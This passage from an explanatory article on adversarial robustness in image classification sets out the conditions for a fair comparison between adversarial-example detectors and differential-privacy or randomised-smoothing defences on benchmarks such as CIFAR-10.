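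Adversarial training has improved since then. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 certificates described earlier covered only about 14% of images at a 2-norm of 1.5, and an attack at 8/255 can exceed that norm. But adversarial training offers no guarantee, so a stronger attack could lower the 74% accuracy.

### What a fair test needs

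A fair test of a detector against a differential-privacy defence would have to meet several conditions:

- **The same task.** Both systems should use the same images and comparable classifiers, with the same pretraining. Carlini and Wagner warn against relying on MNIST alone, because defences that worked there often failed on CIFAR-10.
- **The same attack limits.** The norm and the largest change should be the same for both. DeepFool has no size limit, so the test should count its examples only up to a stated size.
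- **An adaptive attack on each complete system.** The attack on the detector has to fool the classifier and avoid the alarm. The attack on the noisy classifier has to average gradients over enough noise draws. Reusing one set of adversarial examples for both would not be enough.
- **The same share of refused images.** A classifier that refuses 40% of unaltered inputs should not compete with a detector that refuses 1%. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%, preferably with the full curve.
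- **A common measure.** Robust accuracy with detection would work for both systems, with guaranteed results separate from results under particular attacks. The test should also report how many attacked images each system labels correctly, since an alarm does not replace the missing label.
- **Strong baselines.** These should include modern randomised smoothing and an adversarially trained network that may also refuse inputs. Tramèr's check would add the accuracy of the best classifier at half the detector's attack size.
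- **Computing time and public code.** PixelDP typically needs about 300 runs to certify an image, while the detector in *Shapes are not enough* adds one query to another network. Cullen and colleagues point to a competition for checking neural networks, VNN-COMP, which uses shared code and prescribed computers to compare methods.

Aldahdooh (2021) compared eight detectors under different scenarios on four data sets. A similar study could also test randomised smoothing with refusals under the same conditions.
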